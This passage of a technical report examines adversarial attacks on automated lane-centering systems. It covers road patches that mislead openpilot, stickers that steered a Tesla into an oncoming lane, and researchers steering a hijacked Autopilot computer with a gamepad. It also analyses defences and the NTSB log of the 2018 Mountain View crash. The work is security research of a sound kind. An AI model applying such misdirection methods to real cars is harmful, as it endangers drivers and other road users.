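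Defences that reduce the wrong steering at its source have had larger effects than any limit in these experiments. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, noticed that openpilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car neared a dirty road patch. They modified openpilot to respond to that drop. The modified system estimates how uncertain each point of the lane is and plans a path that stays inside the lane even if the points are wrong by that much. It can also fall back on the image from the last 0.35 seconds in which its confidence was highest, and it brakes.

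In simulation at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the patches moved the car sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 m with the original openpilot and by 0.1 to 0.4 m with the modified version. A RAV4 would have stayed inside a highway lane in all of those runs, though not always inside a lane on a local road. The steering limit had no visible effect on these results. Jiao and colleagues kept the maximum steering angle at 50°, and 50° at the steering wheel would give the illustrative car more than twice the lateral acceleration that Regulation 79 allows at 20 m/s.

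Their defence depends on the confidence score, a weakness that a fixed limit doesn't share. Jiao and colleagues used patches made with the original attack method, and they don't report any designed to mislead openpilot while keeping its confidence high. If such a patch is possible, the modified version would operate as normal, whereas a limit on torque or lateral acceleration would still apply.

A check based on separate information about the route avoids that dependence on the camera. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports tests of adversarial patches on driving agents, programs that drive a car along a set route in the CARLA simulator. The patches changed the direction in which one agent's neural network aimed, but they hardly changed the steering commands, because the agent also applied rules based on its GPS position. A patch made the car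 leave its lane only after the researchers switched those rules off.

These agents are not lane-keeping systems, and a simulator can provide more accurate position and route data than a car gets between tall buildings or at roadworks. The result still supports the case for limiting steering relative to the road's expected curvature.

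## Evidence from production cars and crashes

Most of the attack experiments used simulated cars, and the Camry that hit the cardboard boxes was a real car steered by openpilot. Production cars, as sold, run different software and have their own steering limits, which their makers seldom publish. Evidence about these cars comes from a sticker test on a Tesla, a few crash investigations, and the recalls and complaints that owners and regulators file.

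### Stickers at an intersection

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese internet company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Model S 75 running software from early 2018. Autopilot is Tesla's set of driver assistance functions, which includes adaptive cruise control and Autosteer, its lane-keeping function.

The researchers first tried to make Tesla's lane recognition miss a real lane line. Patches around the line worked, but even the smallest effective ones were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The lab concluded that the lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines.

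A network that accepts broken lines might also accept things that aren't lines. When the researchers added three small squares to a camera image, the software detected a lane with high confidence. They then stuck small stickers on the ground in an intersection and let the car cross with Autosteer on. The car followed the stickers as if they continued the line on its right. Halfway across, it treated the line that should have been on its left as its right-hand boundary and drove into the oncoming lane.

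The lab's report gives neither the car's speed nor the distance it moved sideways, so the lateral acceleration can't be calculated from it. Suppose the car moves over one 3.5 m lane while crossing 30 m of intersection at 40 km/h. The crossing takes 2.7 seconds, and if the car turns left for half of that time and right for the other half, it needs a lateral acceleration of about 1.9 m/s². A ceiling of 3 m/s² would allow this. Above roughly 50 km/h, the ceiling would prevent the car from completing the move within 30 m, but the car would still end up partly in the wrong lane.

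An intersection is a favourable place for this attack because the ordinary lane lines stop there, so the stickers had no real line to compete with. The test therefore doesn't show that three stickers could pull a Tesla out of a clearly marked motorway lane, and the lab's trouble hiding a real line suggests that this would be harder. Tesla has also replaced the software many times since, and comparable public tests on current production cars are hard to find.

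In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla said the demonstration is "not a real-world concern" because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time" with the steering wheel or brakes. Experts cited in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* also considered the trick outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

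Tesla is probably right that a driver can overpower the steering, since carmakers limit lane-keeping torque for that purpose. But the lab did not measure when a driver would have noticed the wrong turn. In the example above, an attentive driver with the reaction times measured on BMW's test drives would start to correct before the car had finished changing lanes, but a driver who was looking elsewhere might reach the oncoming traffic before reacting.

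Another of the lab's experiments bears more directly on steering limits, although it isn't a misdirection attack. After breaking into the Autopilot computer, the researchers steered the car with a gamepad by sending their own steering angles to the power steering. This worked at around 8 km/h just after the driver shifted from reverse to drive, and at high speed "without limitations" when adaptive cruise control was on. The lab lists no angles or lateral accelerations, so "without limitations" may mean only that the power steering kept accepting commands. If it means that the power steering would accept any angle at high speed, the car's protection against violent steering depended on the computer that the researchers had taken over. An attack with a false lane line leaves that computer's own limits in place. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018, before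 the lab reported it.

### The Mountain View crash, second by second

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The car had followed the wrong lines on the road, as it would in a misdirection attack, though no attacker was involved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered a log from the wreck and published it at one reading per second in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

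The car was in the second lane from the left. Ahead, the leftmost lane split off as an exit, and a gore, a paved wedge not meant for driving, separated the two lanes. The gore was 192 m long and widened to 5.3 m at the barrier. In the table, negative values mean acceleration to the right.

| Time before impact | Distance to barrier | Speed | Steering wheel angle | Lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
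| 6.9 s | 199 m | 103 km/h | 1.6° left | 0.25 m/s² |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | 103 km/h | 5.6° left | 1.20 m/s² |
| 4.9 s | 142 m | 102 km/h | 0.8° left | 0.05 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | 100 km/h | 0.3° right | −0.05 m/s² |
| 2.9 s | 86 m | 100 km/h | 1.1° right | −0.26 m/s² |
| 1.9 s | 58 m | 105 km/h | 1.0° right | −0.30 m/s² |
| 0.9 s | 28 m | 110 km/h | 3.8° left | 0.35 m/s² |

At 5.9 seconds Autosteer was turning the car towards the gore. Two seconds later the car was roughly centred between the lines on either side of the gore, as it would be in a real lane. With no vehicle ahead to follow, the cruise control began to accelerate towards the 75 mph (121 km/h) the driver had set. The car hit the barrier at 114 km/h. The driver did not brake or steer, and neither the forward collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking responded, because Tesla had not designed them to detect that kind of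 object.

The highest recorded lateral acceleration was 1.2 m/s², which is 40% of Regulation 79's ceiling of 3 m/s², so the turn was mild by that standard. The steering angle of 5.6° supports this measurement, because at this speed it would also produce about 1.2 m/s² on the illustrative car from the earlier calculations, with moderate tyre slip.

Lateral acceleration could have peaked higher between two readings, and the road's geometry helps to judge how likely that is. If the acceleration changed evenly from one reading to the next, the car had moved about 2.8 m to the left by 3.9 seconds before impact. This agrees well with the position of the gore's centre, which was about 2.9 m from the centre of a 3.6 m lane at that point if the gore widened evenly. If the acceleration had risen from 1.2 to 3 m/s² and fallen back within the next second, at the 5 m/s³ that Regulation 79 allows, the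 car would have ended up about 1.6 m further left, with its centre past the far line of the gore.

The agreement may be partly luck, because continuing the same calculation to the moment of impact puts the car more than 2 m too far left. Small errors accumulate, and the log does not capture brief corrections. The car's lateral acceleration could well have peaked somewhat above 1.2 m/s², but the car could not have sustained a turn at 3 m/s².

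A stricter limit on lateral acceleration would hardly have helped. A car limited to 0.8 m/s², the lowest value a carmaker may declare at this speed, could have moved the same 2.9 m in about 2.8 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds in the recorded move. It would, however, have arrived with more sideways speed. The NTSB's log doesn't include the motor's torque, so it can't be used to determine how close the car came to a torque limit.

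### Why the car followed the wrong lines

The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. The line on the right of the gore, which marked the left edge of the car's proper lane, was worn and faded, and the line on the left of the gore was easier to see. Tesla's engineers thought that the system had briefly lost its lane, had picked out the stronger line on the left, or both. The sun was also low and slightly to the left of the camera's view. Video might have shown why the car turned, but the local newspaper The Almanac reported that, according to an NTSB investigator, the crash had damaged the car's computer too heavily for any to be recovered.

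By 3.5 seconds before impact, the system had detected lane lines again. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* quotes the NTSB as saying that the car had a "right high-confidence lane line" and was tracking the lines on both sides of the gore, which is not a traffic lane. The car was well centred between those lines.

Tesla told customers to use Autosteer on highways with a central divider and no cross-traffic, and not where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". Those instructions exclude the intersection in the Tencent lab's test and arguably the worn lines at Mountain View. But drivers could switch Autosteer on wherever the system detected lane markings.

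### A driver who had time

At the acceleration recorded in the log, a car with a RAV4's highway margin would have crossed the lane line about 5.4 seconds before impact. That fits the NTSB's finding that the Model X was still more than 500 feet (152 m) from the barrier when it entered the gore. The crossing would have come no more than about 1.5 seconds after the turn began, so only a driver who reacted quickly could have kept the car in its lane.

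Avoiding the barrier was much easier. Even a driver who needed the Californian handbook's full 2.5 seconds to react would have had around three seconds left to steer or brake, so the drift was recoverable in the weaker sense.

The driver did not intervene. According to the NTSB, a game was open on his phone and the phone's data traffic was consistent with playing, but investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone. Autosteer registered no torque from his hands in the last six seconds, although hands can rest on a wheel without producing any. When the car was following another vehicle on a divided highway, the first hands-off warning came after three minutes, twelve times as long as Regulation 79 allows. Tesla later shortened the interval and, in June 2018, added an immediate alert for cases in which the system detects unusual lane lines and no hands on the wheel.

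Another car had crushed the crash cushion at the end of the barrier 11 days earlier, and nobody had repaired it. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

The same driver had corrected the same fault before. His family and a friend said that Autopilot had steered towards this gore several times. The NTSB searched about two weeks of his morning drives and found two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. Each time, Autosteer turned left, apparently near the gore, and the driver steered back right within two seconds. The car had detected his hands on the wheel. On 19 March he wrote to a friend that Autopilot had almost led him to hit the median "again".

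These two corrections are the best field evidence for Tesla's argument that a driver can override the steering. The evidence is much weaker than it would otherwise be because the driver knew where the car was likely to go wrong and may have been holding the wheel for that reason. The NTSB doesn't report how far the car had moved either time. In the fatal swerve it moved about 1.4 m within two seconds, enough to put part of it over the line, so the driver may also have corrected the earlier drifts only after the car had partly left its lane.

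He knew about the problem but still crashed there four days later. ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* quotes the NTSB's chairman, who wondered why someone who knew the car misbehaved at that spot was not at least more vigilant there. One answer is that drivers can easily forget the problem when the car drives well for the rest of the trip.

### Recalls and owner complaints

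Few crashes involving lane keeping begin with unwanted steering. The NTSB's report covers three other Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on. In two, the car drove into a lorry crossing its path, and in the third it hit a parked fire engine. Counting Autopilot crashes therefore greatly overstates how often unwanted steering is the cause.

Recall titles can mislead in the same way. AutoSoftToday's *Software Recalls Overview* lists a VinFast recall of August 2025 for "Unexpected Steering Wheel Movement", which could mean a lane-keeping fault or some other steering fault. A notice with similar wording, NHTSA's *Recall* (2025), concerns steering wheels that may turn while the car is stationary. The AutoSoftToday list also includes 24,214 Rivians whose hands-free system may misidentify other vehicles, a perception fault that may or may not affect the steering.

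Tesla's Autosteer recall is much larger, at 2,031,220 vehicles according to Consumer Reports. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes the remedy as additional controls and alerts to keep drivers' hands on the wheel and their attention on the road. The remedy does not disable Autosteer. It addresses the driver's role in the Mountain View crash, and the log suggests this was the right thing to address, but it does not give an attentive driver more time to react.

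Owners' complaints come closer to describing unwanted steering. VehicleFlaws' *LANE DEPARTURE*, a tally of complaints to NHTSA, lists 79 about lane-keeping steering across all makes, eight of them involving crashes. That is very few for such a common feature, and the tally doesn't separate cars that steered wrongly from cars that failed to steer.

Some relevant complaints are filed elsewhere, including one in a list called *2021 Toyota RAV4 electrical problems*. The owner reports that a tyre crossed the white line and that lane keeping then pulled the opposite way and "would not allow me to correct". The accident wrote off the car. If the account is accurate, it contradicts the assumption that drivers can always overpower the motor. A power steering fault could explain it, or the driver could have been frightened and mistaken the car's own motion for resistance. The complaint is unverified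 and includes no torque measurement.

Defect investigations could resolve such cases. While investigating the Mountain View crash, the NTSB found no relevant recall or open investigation in NHTSA's database. But it also criticised NHTSA's defects office for failing to examine Autopilot thoroughly, so the lack of records was weak evidence that the cars had no problem.

### What goes unrecorded

A single good log, from the Mountain View crash, is enough to show that mild steering, well within the limits that regulators permit, can be fatal. But the number of crashes can't establish how often a false lane line would have this result.

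Crash investigations can understate how often drivers correct false turns, because a corrected turn usually doesn't prompt an investigation. If drivers corrected 999 of every 1,000 false turns and the last one ended in a serious crash, investigators would examine only the crash, and a count of investigated cases would show drivers failing every time. The two corrected swerves at Mountain View came to light only because the driver later died at the same place. The NTSB had looked only at his morning commutes and accepted that there may have been more.

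The bias can also hide attacks. A misdirection leaves no trace if the driver corrects it. When one ends in a crash, investigators may find a worn road, a destroyed computer and no video. So the absence of known attacks in crash records is only modest evidence that none has occurred.

Better recorders would help with part of this. The NTSB found that most cars' crash recorders don't store whether a partial automation system was active, and that there is no standard for what data to record. It had already asked the US government to require data on how often and for how long such systems act, along with reports of incidents and of the miles driven with them switched on. In February 2020 it rated the response to all three requests unacceptable. Even with those data, investigators could not tell whether a torque limit had held unless the data also included the motor's torque, recorded many times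 per second. The Mountain View log had one reading per second, so it covered the whole turn into the gore with three readings.
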